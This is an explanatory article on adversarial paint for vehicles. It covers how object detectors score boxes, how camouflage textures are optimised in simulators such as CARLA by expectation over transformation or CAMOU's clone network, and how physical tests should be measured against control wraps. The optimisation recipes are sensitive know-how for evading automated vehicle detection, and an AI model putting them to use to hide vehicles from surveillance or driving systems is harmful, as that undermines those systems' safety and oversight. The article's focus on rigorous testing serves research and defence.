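# Adversarial vehicle paint: designing it in simulation, testing it on real cars, and why the results differ

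## How vehicle detectors work and how paint can fool them

Adversarial vehicle paint is a surface pattern with colours chosen by a computer to make software that finds vehicles in camera images miss the painted vehicle or mistake it for something else. The software is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. The "paint" is usually printed film or paper stuck to the bodywork. Researchers have published such patterns since about 2018. They have designed nearly all of the patterns in a simulator or similar graphics program, and most of the testing has used only simulation or toy-sized cars.

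An early exception appears in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019). The researchers put a computed pattern on a champagne-coloured Volvo XC60 and a white Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres clear so that the cars could still drive. They took 120 photographs in five places, from 8 to 12 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. A person looking at the photographs sees a car with odd paintwork. The detector found the plain cars every time, but with the pattern on, it correctly reported a car in only 29 of the 120 photographs (24%) and in 120 of 453 video frames from the same angles. The test covered a quarter of the circle around the car, so it doesn't show how well the pattern works from other angles or from farther away.

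### From pixels to boxes

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns this grid into a list of boxes. The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on photographs in which people have marked the objects. Most detectors in this field were trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs covering 80 classes of everyday objects.

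YOLOv3, a widely used detector, makes a good example because Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, computed a much-cited vehicle pattern against it. In a common configuration it shrinks the image to 416 by 416 pixels, lays three grids over it, from coarse to fine, and proposes three boxes in every grid cell. That makes 10,647 candidate boxes for a single image. For each candidate the network outputs

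$$b = (b_x, b_y, b_w, b_h, b_{obj}, b_{cls})$$

Here $b_x$ and $b_y$ are the coordinates of the box's centre, and $b_w$ and $b_h$ are its width and height. $b_{obj}$ is the network's score for the box holding any object, and $b_{cls}$ is a list of 80 probabilities, one per class. Multiplying the object score by the probability of "car" gives the confidence that the box holds a car. If both are 0.95, the confidence is about 0.90.

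Nearly all of the candidates lie on road, sky or buildings and have scores close to zero. The program discards every box that scores below a set value, the confidence threshold. This typically leaves a cluster of slightly different boxes around each real object, which a second step, non-maximum suppression, reduces to one. The program keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, then repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. It measures overlap as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones.

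The person who runs the detector chooses the confidence threshold and the overlap limit, and these settings determine what counts as a miss. A claim that a car "vanished" therefore means little without the threshold. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a full-size Peugeot 307 and used a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an overlap limit of 0.5. In one example, the pattern lowered the detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, which was still well above the threshold, so the car was detected. With a threshold of 0.75, the program would have discarded the same box, and the photograph would have counted as a miss.

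Sometimes the detector still draws a box around the car but gives it the wrong label. In some images of Di and colleagues' wrapped car, the label was "vase", "skateboard" or "suitcase". A detector trained on COCO has 80 labels to choose from, so when the pattern lowers the probability of "car", another label ends up with the highest probability.

Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, the simpler models that give one label to a whole image. *Invisibility cloak* (2019), a University of Maryland project, gives the reason: an attack on a classifier has to change one output, while an attack on a detector has to defeat every one of the thousands of candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression makes this worse for the attacker. If a pattern ruins the best box on a car and leaves the second-best alone, the second-best simply takes its place in the output. (Some newer detectors, such as DETR,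 output a short list of boxes directly and do without the suppression step, but there too each box on the car has to fail.)

### Adversarial examples, on a screen and on a road

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, traces the discovery to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and co-authors. A model $f$ with weights $\theta$ gives the right answer $y = f(\theta, x)$ for an image $x$. Without altering the model, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image, often too small for a person to notice, such that $f(\theta, x + \delta) \neq y$.

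An attacker finds $\delta$ with the same mathematics used in training. Training computes how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The attacker extends that calculation back to the pixels to get the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the "car" score. Changing one pixel slightly has little effect, but a 416-by-416 color image holds about half a million numbers, and small changes to all of them can together lower the score a lot while the picture looks the same to a person.

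A car owner with a roll of printed film can change the colour of the car's surface but cannot set the camera's pixels directly. What reaches the detector also depends on the camera's position and the lighting. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a car 1.8 metres across fills about 170 of those pixels at 10 metres and about 35 at 50 metres. A stripe 5 centimetres wide covers about five pixels at 10 metres and one at 50, so fine detail that affected the detector up close is blurred away at the longer distance. Moving the camera to the side foreshortens the doors and brings the bonnet into view. Low sun shifts every colour, and a reflection on glossy film can replace part of the pattern with white glare.

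*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which minor changes of angle were enough to make ordinary adversarial examples fail. Some researchers at the time concluded that real systems might be safe in practice. Wei and colleagues conclude instead that a physical attack needs a much stronger pattern than a digital one, because a camera has to pick it up, and that people can therefore usually see it too. Designers of vehicle camouflage gave up almost from the start on making the pattern invisible to people.

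### Why the flat patch gave way to full-surface camouflage

The first physical attacks on detectors mostly used an adversarial patch, a computed pattern on one small, usually flat, area. A patch suits a stop sign, which is flat and which drivers see from the front. It is poorly suited to a car because a viewer walking around the car loses sight of any single panel within about a quarter turn, and a pedestrian or parked van can block the panel from view.

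One way around the problem was to change the patch according to the camera's position. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* did this with flat screens fixed to a car. It worked, but as *TACO* (2024), a study of camouflage for trucks, points out, the method requires electronic displays on the vehicle and knowledge of where the camera is. A driver passing cameras they have not noticed is unlikely to have either.

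The other way was to cover the whole body, so that some of the pattern faces the camera from any angle. This is adversarial camouflage, a computed pattern over much or all of an object's surface that is meant to make a detector fail from many viewpoints. *CAMOU*, the 2018 paper that began this work on vehicles, used a simulator to learn a pattern. It and several successors repeated one square design across the body. Wang and colleagues objected that a repeated square is still essentially a patch, and computed the colour of each part of the surface separately.

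Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used only rendered images, includes a fairly clean test of coverage. An older method, DAS, put its pattern on only the roof, bonnet and doors. The detector YOLOv5 was correct 92% of the time on the plain car, 73% with the DAS pattern and 61% with a full-surface version of DAS. Three other detectors showed the same ordering, with full coverage lowering accuracy by a further 11 to 19 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' own pattern brought YOLOv5 down to 32%, so coverage accounts for part of the gain and the way of computing the pattern accounts for the rest.

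Even with optimised paint, "full" coverage leaves out the windows, lights and tyres, which a car needs to drive and which look like parts of a car. Di and colleagues found that these uncovered parts sometimes led the detector to give the car a related label, such as "truck" or "bus", when it might otherwise have missed the car completely.

### Texture maps and simulators

To compute a pattern for a curved car body, the attacker needs to represent the body's colours as a flat image. Graphics programs do this with a texture map, or UV map (after the letters for its two coordinates), which specifies the colour of each point on a 3D surface. Like a paper cut-out of the car before folding, the map has one patch for the left front door and another for the roof. Changing a pixel in the map changes one spot on the car in every view of it. The attacker optimises this map and later prints it.

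The views come from a driving simulator, a game-engine program that renders roads, vehicles, weather and cameras. Researchers usually choose CARLA, an open-source simulator made for automated-driving research. Wang and colleagues used CARLA images from many angles and distances, 12,500 to compute their pattern and 3,000 to test it. The simulator automatically supplies the car's exact position in each image. Computing the pattern takes thousands of small corrections, and rewrapping a real car for each one would be impractical.

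### Expectation over transformation

The standard method for making a pattern hold up across viewpoints is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The idea is to stop optimising for one picture and optimise for the average over many. In their notation, slightly adapted, the attacker looks for the texture $x'$ that solves

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

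The letter $t$ stands for one transformation from the texture to the finished image, with a particular camera position, distance and light. $T$ is the collection of conditions that the attacker wants to cover, with a probability for each, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over random draws from it. $P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label the attacker wants when it receives the object as rendered under $t$. Because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, a texture cannot score well if it succeeds from the front but fails from the side. The second half of the formula keeps the object looking like the original. In it, $x$ is the original texture, $d$ measures how different the two renderings would look to a person, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters.

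The program estimates the average because it can't be computed exactly. At each step, Athalye and colleagues rendered a batch of 40 views, at least eight of them new, computed the gradient of the mean score with respect to the texture, and used it to adjust the texture slightly. With simple rendering and a fixed pose, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The image is therefore $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture and $M$ and $b$ depend on the pose, so the gradient is easy to carry back from image to texture.

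"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested 200 combinations of object and target label in simulation. The model gave the target label in 83% of views on average, though much less often for some combinations. The paper then tested two 3D-printed objects. The model classified a turtle as a "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two. It classified a baseball as "espresso" in 59 of 100, as something else wrong in 31 and as a baseball in ten. Fooling a classifier with a hand-sized object is far easier than fooling a detector with a car, but these results disproved the belief that physical adversarial examples could not survive a change of viewpoint.

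For vehicles, researchers usually turn the formula round. In place of raising the probability of a wrong label they lower the detector's score for the right one:

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[s_{car}(t(x'))\big]$$

with $s_{car}$ standing for the confidence of the boxes on the car. The term that keeps the object looking like itself drops out or shrinks to a mild preference for smooth colour, since an oddly painted car is acceptable.

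The result depends on $T$. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger change to the texture. They also acknowledged that the true range of physical conditions cannot be specified exactly, so they optimised over an approximation and hoped the texture would still work in the real world. It did for the turtle, but it may not for a car, and even simulator tests give reason for doubt. *ALLUDE* (2026) tested textures on a simulated Audi E-Tron and found that one fixed texture held the detector DETR at zero accuracy in all nine weather conditions. When the camera moved along a path, every texture in the comparison became much less effective. With RAUCA, a published pattern, DETR's accuracy was 0.00 across the weather conditions but averaged 0.46 with the moving camera, on a scale from 0 to 1.

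### What the attacker knows about the detector

Computing the gradient in these formulas requires the detector's weights. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, including these weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the results. According to Wei and colleagues, black-box attackers usually collect many pairs of images and results, train a substitute model on them, and attack the substitute in the hope that the pattern also works on the original. Wei and colleagues also describe a grey-box attacker, who knows the model's structure and can query it but lacks its weights.

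Most vehicle studies take the simpler approach of computing a pattern white-box against one public detector and then testing it on others. Wang and colleagues' YOLOv5 figures above come from such a test, because the pattern was computed against YOLOv3. This approach relies on transfer, which is a pattern's effect on a detector, vehicle or setting it was not designed for. Public detectors share training data and often much of their design, so the results probably overstate how well patterns transfer to other detectors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested known sign attacks on commercial systems in four car models from best-selling brands in the United States, and found that success did not generalise across car models or types of sign.

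### The stages from a computed pattern to the road

A pattern passes through up to five stages, and researchers can stop and measure at any of them.

1. Rendered image. The computer draws the patterned vehicle in a virtual scene and the detector runs on the picture. Even here a change of renderer matters. When the researchers behind *ACTIVE* (2023) put Wang and colleagues' texture into a simulator with more realistic materials, detectors still found the car with high scores, and the researchers pointed to reflections on the metallic body that can hide the texture.
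2. Print. The pattern becomes ink on film or paper. Printers reproduce a smaller range of colours than screens show, so some of the computed colours shift.
3. Scale model. The team sticks the print on a miniature car and photographs it, which brings in real light and a real camera. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) used a 1:24 Audi Q5, and *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) a 1:12 Audi E-Tron. A variant in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) skips the ink and projects the camouflage onto 3D-printed models.
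4. Full-size car. Now there are panel gaps, weather, real viewing distances and often a body shape that differs from the one in the computer. Di and colleagues had to refit their texture from another vehicle to the Peugeot and enlarge it from the size of a 1:24 model. They measured a much weaker effect on the real car than in simulation.
5. Driving system. In an automated vehicle the detector feeds other software that tracks objects over time and decides when to brake. A detector error may go no further. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study in which pedestrians carried adversarial patches meant to register as stop signs, found several cases where the detector reported stop signs at a high rate and the car did not stop.

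A result applies to the stage of testing that produced it. Di and colleagues attribute the scarcity of full-size tests to cost, labour and the difficulty of keeping light and weather constant. In their own study, they photographed the wrapped car about a week after the plain one because the film had to be produced and fitted.

### Who needs to know

Makers of automated vehicles have the most obvious interest in adversarial paint, since their vehicles may hit a car that the software misses. The last stage matters most to them. Their systems receive many frames a second, so a pattern that hides a car in a fifth of the frames may not affect braking.

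A roadside surveillance camera sees each passing vehicle only briefly, so a few missed frames could matter more there. The police and others use detection software to search footage that no one has time to watch. A car that the detector draws no box around is still on the recording, as TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) explains, but the software may not flag it as a vehicle. Armed forces also have a use for vehicles that automatic systems overlook, and some of the research comes from them. Most of Wang's team worked at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

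Some people also want adversarial patterns because they object to being tracked. Bill Swearingen, the researcher who wrapped the Toyota, wants to give people a way to "opt out of being tracked", and companies already sell clothing with patterns meant to defeat face recognition. These buyers are the least able to check what they have bought, because they cannot see what the camera's software reports. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) calls the clothing mostly "security theater" and adds that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology." Car wraps need the same testing before buyers can trust them, and they cost much more than shirts.

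## Defining the test: goals, measures and controls

Anyone testing a wrap should write down what will count as success before photographing the car. In a large set of photographs, the vision system nearly always fails in some way on a few, and a tester who defines success afterwards can choose the definition that makes the wrap look effective.

### The goal

The designer of a pattern may want the detector to draw no box on the car, to draw one with the wrong class, or only to give the car a lower confidence score. Each goal needs its own measure. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) measures the first two separately. Its disappearance rate is the share of real objects that don't overlap any predicted box with a confidence above 0.5. Its misclassification rate is the share of predicted boxes that overlap a real object but have the wrong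 class, again with a confidence above 0.5. A tester can't add the two rates to get a total failure rate because they have different denominators, objects and boxes.

Whether a wrong label counts as success depends on what the detector is used for. An automated vehicle that mistakes a car for a truck will probably still brake for it, but a police search for cars may miss it. Wei and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

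Lowering the detector's confidence is the weakest goal, because the detector may still find the car. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) measures the reduction by comparing the detector's object scores with and without the printed patch. This comparison indicates how close a pattern came to working, but a tester shouldn't report a lower score as evasion.

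### The attacker, the detector and the viewing conditions

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size Audi in film to attack a driving system that merges several camera views into one bird's-eye-view map of the road. While preparing the pattern, their attacker may read the car's exact position from a simulator, render every scene a second time without the car, and compute gradients through one model's weights, but can do none of this once the film is on the car. In the black-box tests, the attacker knows only that the target builds a bird's-eye-view map. The attacker can never tamper with the target's training data, weights or cameras. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, add that the attacker cannot change the pattern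 from one view to the next and does not fully control where the cameras will be.

A description of the test should specify the detector's exact weights as well as its name. Lyu and colleagues found that published models did much worse on simulator images than their developers had reported on real ones, so the researchers trained the models further on 500 simulated samples before the simulated tests. This was reasonable, but the retrained models have different weights from the published ones and may have different weaknesses.

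The range of distances and angles tested can change the result more than anything else. Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. The patches were meant to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label, and they succeeded in 45% of the photographs. The success rate was 63% from less than a metre away and within 15 degrees of the front, but only 0.2% from the same distance and more than 45 degrees to the side. In *ALLUDE*'s simulated tests, attacks succeeded in 65% of settings when the camera circled close to the object and in 45% when it circled farther out.

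### Precision, miss rate and AP50

The common measures start from three counts. A true positive (TP) is a predicted box that has the right class and overlaps a real car by at least 0.5, measured as intersection over union. A false positive (FP) is a predicted box that fails this test, and a false negative (FN) is a real car without a true positive. Then

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad MR = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - R$$

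Precision, $P$, is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall, $R$, is the share of the cars it finds, and the miss rate, $MR$, is $1 - R$.

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The program sorts the boxes by confidence and accepts them one at a time from the top, recalculating $P$ and $R$ after each. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

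$$AP = \sum_i (R_{i+1} - R_i)\,P_{i+1}$$

AP50, which many papers write as AP@0.5, is this figure with the overlap limit at 0.5. The mean over several classes is mAP.

For example, a detector might process four photographs, each containing one car, and output boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. All the boxes are correct except the one at 0.6, so the detector misses one car. Going from highest to lowest confidence, each correct box raises recall by 0.25, and the precision after each is 1, 1 and 0.75. AP50 is therefore 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69.

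Now suppose a wrap halves all four confidences. The boxes stay in the same order, so AP50 is still 0.69. But at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector now finds none of the four cars instead of two, so the miss rate rises from 50% to 100%. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) makes the same point about faces, where an attack can push every real face below the threshold without changing AP.

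AP50 can also fall when the detector still sees the object. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, studied patches on pedestrians and found that a patch sometimes breaks one good box into several small ones, or leaves a single box around the upper body. No box overlaps the person by 0.5, so the person counts as missed, although a vehicle would still slow down. Their stricter measure, the practical attack success rate, is

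$$PASR = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(x_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of images in which the detector finds anyone without a patch. $A(x_t)$ is 1 if at least one person in the patched image $x_t$ has no predicted box touching them at all, and 0 otherwise.

They computed all three measures for an existing patch made against YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3. The mAP fell to 32 from 100, the starting value because they treat the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the truth. The ordinary success rate, which counts people without a well-placed box, was 52%, and PASR was 36%. PASR can also be higher than the ordinary success rate, because it counts images, and one missed person in a crowd is enough for an image to count. For a patch made against YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv4, PASR was 35% and the ordinary success rate was 30%.

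A detector's precision can get worse while its miss rate improves. Using a scale model of a car, Di and colleagues found that camouflage cut YOLOv5's precision from 97% to 45% but also lowered its miss rate from 32% to 20%, so the detector drew many more wrong boxes but overlooked the car less often.

The miss rate is the natural main measure for a wrap meant to hide a car. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a simulated comparison of 23 attacks and 48 detectors, argues for recall on the same grounds, since one minus recall is the share of objects the detector got wrong. Much of the camouflage literature still relies on AP50. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses it to measure attack effectiveness, citing earlier practice.

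### Choosing the threshold

The Peugeot example showed how a different confidence threshold can turn one detection into a miss. Over a set of photographs, changing the threshold can greatly change the miss rate, even though the photographs and the paint stay the same. Suppose the detector's confidence in a painted car is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. At Di and colleagues' threshold of 0.25, the detector misses the car in 8% of the photographs. At 0.3, the setting in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), it misses 17%. At 0.5 it misses half, and at 0.7, the setting in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), it misses 83%.

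A tester can avoid this by setting the threshold on unpainted cars and then keeping it fixed. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* chose a threshold that kept precision above 0.99. Publishing the raw confidence scores is better still, because readers can then apply their own system's threshold.

### Four meanings of "attack success rate"

Many papers report an attack success rate (ASR), but they calculate it in different ways. Suppose a team photographs a car from $n = 100$ positions, both unpainted and with the optimised wrap. The detector finds the unpainted car in $n_0 = 90$ photographs and the wrapped car in $n_a = 60$. Let $\ell$ be the number of positions where the detector finds the unpainted car but misses the wrapped one.

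| Calculation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate with the wrap | $1 - n_a/n$ | 40% |
| Attack gain | $(n_0 - n_a)/n$ | 30 points |
| Relative drop | $1 - n_a/n_0$ | 33% |
| Paired loss | $\ell/n_0$ | 33% to 44% |

Cao and colleagues define the ordinary ASR as the miss rate, which here includes ten photographs with detection failures that the wrap did not cause. Yuan and Zhang subtract such failures and call the result attack gain. Lian and colleagues use the relative drop and apply it to both AP and recall.

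Wei and colleagues count only objects that the detector found before the attack, and Lyu and colleagues do the same for their Audi. The result depends on which photographs fail. Suppose the detector misses the car in 10 of 100 photographs before the wrap is applied and in 40 afterwards. If the 10 original misses are among the 40, the detector has lost the car in 30 of the 90 photographs where it first found it, or 33%. If the wrap makes the car visible in all 10, the detector has lost it in 40 of the 90, or 44%. This method also needs matching photographs from before and after the attack. A simulator produces them automatically, but on a real road the light has changed by the time the wrap is on.

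### The control wrap

The team can't tell from the four figures alone whether the optimisation had any effect, because any loud pattern may confuse a detector trained on photographs of mostly plain cars. To find out, the team also needs to test a control wrap, which has an ordinary or random pattern and covers the same panels of the same car.

Suppose the detector finds the car in 90 of 100 photographs with no wrap, 75 of 100 with a random wrap, and 60 of 100 with the optimised wrap. The optimised wrap reduces detections by 30, but a random wrap alone reduces them by 15, so only the remaining 15 are due to optimisation. Reporting a 30-point drop as the effect of optimisation would overstate it by a factor of two.

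*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* tested clothing on simulated people. The detector missed 5% of them in ordinary clothes, 38% in clothes with a randomly placed pattern and 86% in clothes with the optimised one. The random pattern therefore accounts for about two fifths of the total increase in misses.

For cars, the best evidence on random-texture controls comes from *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, which presents the RAUCA pattern. In simulated weather not used to compute the pattern, the average AP50 over six detectors was 0.729 for the normal car, 0.591 with a random texture and 0.084 with RAUCA. The random texture therefore accounts for about a fifth of RAUCA's effect. It accounts for about half the effect of FCA, an older pattern by Wang and colleagues, which reached 0.446. DAS, which covers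 only part of the body, lowered AP50 to 0.671, less than the random texture did, so a fair control has to cover the same area as the pattern under test. *CNCA* (2024) found FCA only slightly better than a random pattern in simulation.

Testers also need to run the control on every detector. In the RAUCA test, the random texture lowered AP50 by 0.05 for YOLOv3 and by 0.21 for Faster R-CNN. A tester who applied the YOLOv3 control result to Faster R-CNN would wrongly credit the optimisation with 0.16 of the drop in AP50.

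Subtracting the control works less well when the control itself hides most of the objects. If a random wrap hides the car in 60 of 100 photographs and the optimised wrap hides it in all 100, subtraction gives 40 points, although the optimised wrap defeated the detector everywhere it still could. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) deals with this by counting only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch:

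$$cASR = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

Here $G$ is the set of those images, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails when the adversarial patch replaces the grey one. In the case just described, this conditional ASR is 100%. In the 90/75/60 example it is 15/75, or 20%, provided the optimised wrap hides the car in every image where the random one did.

Fine random noise may be little different from grey paint as a control pattern, because it blurs to an even grey at a distance. A stricter control would shuffle the optimised pattern's colours and shapes, which would remove the optimised arrangement but keep the pattern similarly conspicuous.

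### Repeated runs and fixed viewpoints

A 15-point difference between two sets of 100 photographs has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points if every photograph is treated as an independent trial. The real uncertainty is larger, because photographs taken a step apart are nearly copies of each other, and video frames even more so. *ALLUDE* reports success rates of 56%, 48% and 38% against three detectors, but its statistical test gives a p-value of 0.75, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

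The computation also introduces chance. RAUCA and the Audi pattern both started from a random texture, so a second run would probably produce a different pattern with a somewhat different effect. Rewrapping a real car for each run is expensive, but repeating the computation is practical. Lyu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor. On the road, the easiest useful repeat is to photograph the plain car again after removing the film. If the detector's results on the plain car have changed, the weather or the camera has contributed to the difference between the wrapped and plain cars.

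The team should also fix the camera positions before running the detector on any picture. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes physical studies for often showing isolated successes, which hide how limited a patch is. Simulation makes it easy to test a full grid of positions. Lian and colleagues rendered 7,200 images for each attack, combining ten kinds of weather, eight directions, two heights and five distances with several objects and places. They used the same views for the clean and random-noise controls.

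Tests should also report results separately for each light level. *R-PGA* (2026) did this for a 1:24 model car photographed in strong, normal and low light. GCAC, one of the rival patterns it tested, lowered AP50 to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the unpainted model. GCAC's average of 0.56 therefore does not represent its performance in either condition.

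### What published studies include

Most camouflage studies test an unpainted car as a control. Simulation studies also commonly test random or plain wraps, and have done so since at least *CCA* (2020), which painted one car to hide its neighbours and compared the result with basic colours and random camouflage. Tests on physical objects tend to omit these wraps.

| Study | Test | Unpainted car | Random wrap |
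|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Simulation | Yes | Yes |
| *CNCA* | Simulation | Yes | Yes |
| RAUCA | Simulation | Yes | Yes |
| RAUCA | 1:12 models | Yes | No |
| *R-PGA* | 1:24 model | Yes | No |
| Di and colleagues | Full-size Peugeot | Yes, about a week earlier | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | Full-size Audi | Yes | No |

Cost may explain the lack of a random-pattern control on full-size cars. It is a weak reason to omit one from scale models, since RAUCA and R-PGA each tested six different camouflages on theirs and could presumably have added a random pattern. Rival patterns can't serve as this control because they were optimised too. Lyu and colleagues photographed their Audi with the CNCA pattern for comparison, but this shows only which pattern is stronger, not how much either gains from its design.

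This matters more when the measured effect is small. On the 1:12 models, RAUCA lowered average AP50 from 0.924 to 0.448. If a random print had lowered it by 0.14, as it did in simulation, most of the drop would still be due to RAUCA's design. On the Peugeot, the miss rate rose by at most 13 percentage points for any detector, and a random wrap might have raised it by as much.

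## Searching for a pattern in a driving simulator without gradients

Expectation over transformation needs a gradient that runs from the detector's score all the way back to the paint. For a paint pattern $c$, a rendered image $I$ and a detection score $s$, the chain rule splits that gradient in two:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial c} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial c}$$

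The first factor is the effect of each pixel on the score, which anyone with the detector's weights can compute. The second is the effect of the paint on each pixel, which a game engine doesn't provide. The engine takes a painted car, lights and a camera and returns a picture, with no record of how a slightly greener door would have changed it. *CCA* describes the missing pieces as a "painting function" and a "photographing function" that nobody knows how to write in differentiable form. Attacks on stop signs avoid the problem because a sign is flat, and simple algebra relates one view of it to another. A curved car body needs a full 3D simulation, so the gradient can't be traced from the score back to the paint.

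An attacker could estimate the gradient by nudging each number in the pattern up, then down, and comparing the scores. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, puts the number of evaluations at two for every number in the input. A pattern of 16 by 16 coloured squares has 768 numbers, so it needs 1,536 evaluations. If each evaluation averages over 360 views, as many as *CCA* collected for training, a single correction to the pattern takes about 553,000 rendered images, so the early researchers needed a method that used fewer.

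### What the engine supplies

*CAMOU* used Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, because working with real cars would have been too expensive and slow. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the engine made it possible to vary the pattern, its resolution, the vehicle model, the camera and the surroundings.

CARLA uses the same engine. *CARLA* (2017) describes its first version, which ran as a server that a Python program controlled over a network. This version had ordinary cameras and two "pseudo-sensors", one giving the true distance of every pixel and the other its true class, such as road or vehicle. It offered 18 conditions, combining midday and sunset light with nine kinds of weather. CARLA has since gained lidar, radar and day–night cycles. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that it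 builds traffic lights, signs and lane markings automatically from standard map files.

In November 2021, after the early attacks, CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) let users change the texture of any object while the simulation runs, without opening the Unreal Editor. CARLA's *Change textures through the API* describes how to load an image in Python, copy its pixels into a texture object and apply that to the car. This was the most useful addition for camouflage work because it lets a search program repaint the car thousands of times unattended.

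The CARLA version matters when comparing results. MattRoweEAIF (2024) announced a move to a newer engine with a different lighting system in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*. The older line also continues, and the update in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) is still based on Unreal Engine 4.26. The same texture may look different in the two, so "tested in CARLA" is an incomplete description without the version.

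The experimenter then chooses the places and camera positions to sample. *DTA* (2022), a later study that also rebuilt two of the early attacks for comparison, shows typical choices. It computed patterns for a Toyota Camry using 2,000 views, taken at 250 places in one CARLA town from eight points around the car, with the camera 5 metres away and 15 degrees above it. It tested them on 21,600 views, taken at 200 places in four other towns from three distances, three heights and twelve points around the car. Changing the towns and widening the range of camera positions is good practice because a pattern can otherwise succeed by suiting a particular street.

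### CAMOU's clone network

*CAMOU* works around the missing gradient by training a neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. This clone network takes the pattern, the background scene and the vehicle as input and estimates the detection score without rendering an image. Because the clone is a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient of its estimate with respect to the pattern.

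The search goes round a loop:

1. Paint each pattern in a starting set on the virtual car, render it from the sampled camera positions, and record the real detector's scores.
2. Train the clone to reproduce those scores.
3. Freeze the clone and adjust the pattern by gradient descent until the clone's estimated score is as low as possible, averaged over the camera positions.
4. Paint the new pattern on the virtual car and measure its true average score. Keep it if it is the lowest so far.
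5. Add the pattern to the set and go back to step 2.

Write $f_t(c)$ for the real detector's score on pattern $c$ from camera position $t$, and $f'_t(c;\theta)$ for the estimate from a clone with weights $\theta$. In slightly simplified notation, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c \in C,\; t \in T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f'_t(c;\theta),\, f_t(c)\big)\Big] + \alpha\|\theta\|_2$$

$$\min_{c}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f'_t(c;\theta),\, 0\big)\Big]$$

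$C$ is the set of patterns tried so far, $T$ the set of camera positions, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over them, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the difference between two scores. The term with $\alpha$ keeps the clone's weights small.

The method would probably fail without steps 4 and 5. Gradient descent on the clone searches for patterns with a low estimated score, and for some of those patterns the estimate is wrong. Suppose the clone estimates a score of 0.1 for a new pattern, but the real detector's score is 0.6. Adding the pattern to the training set with its true score corrects the error that led the search to it.

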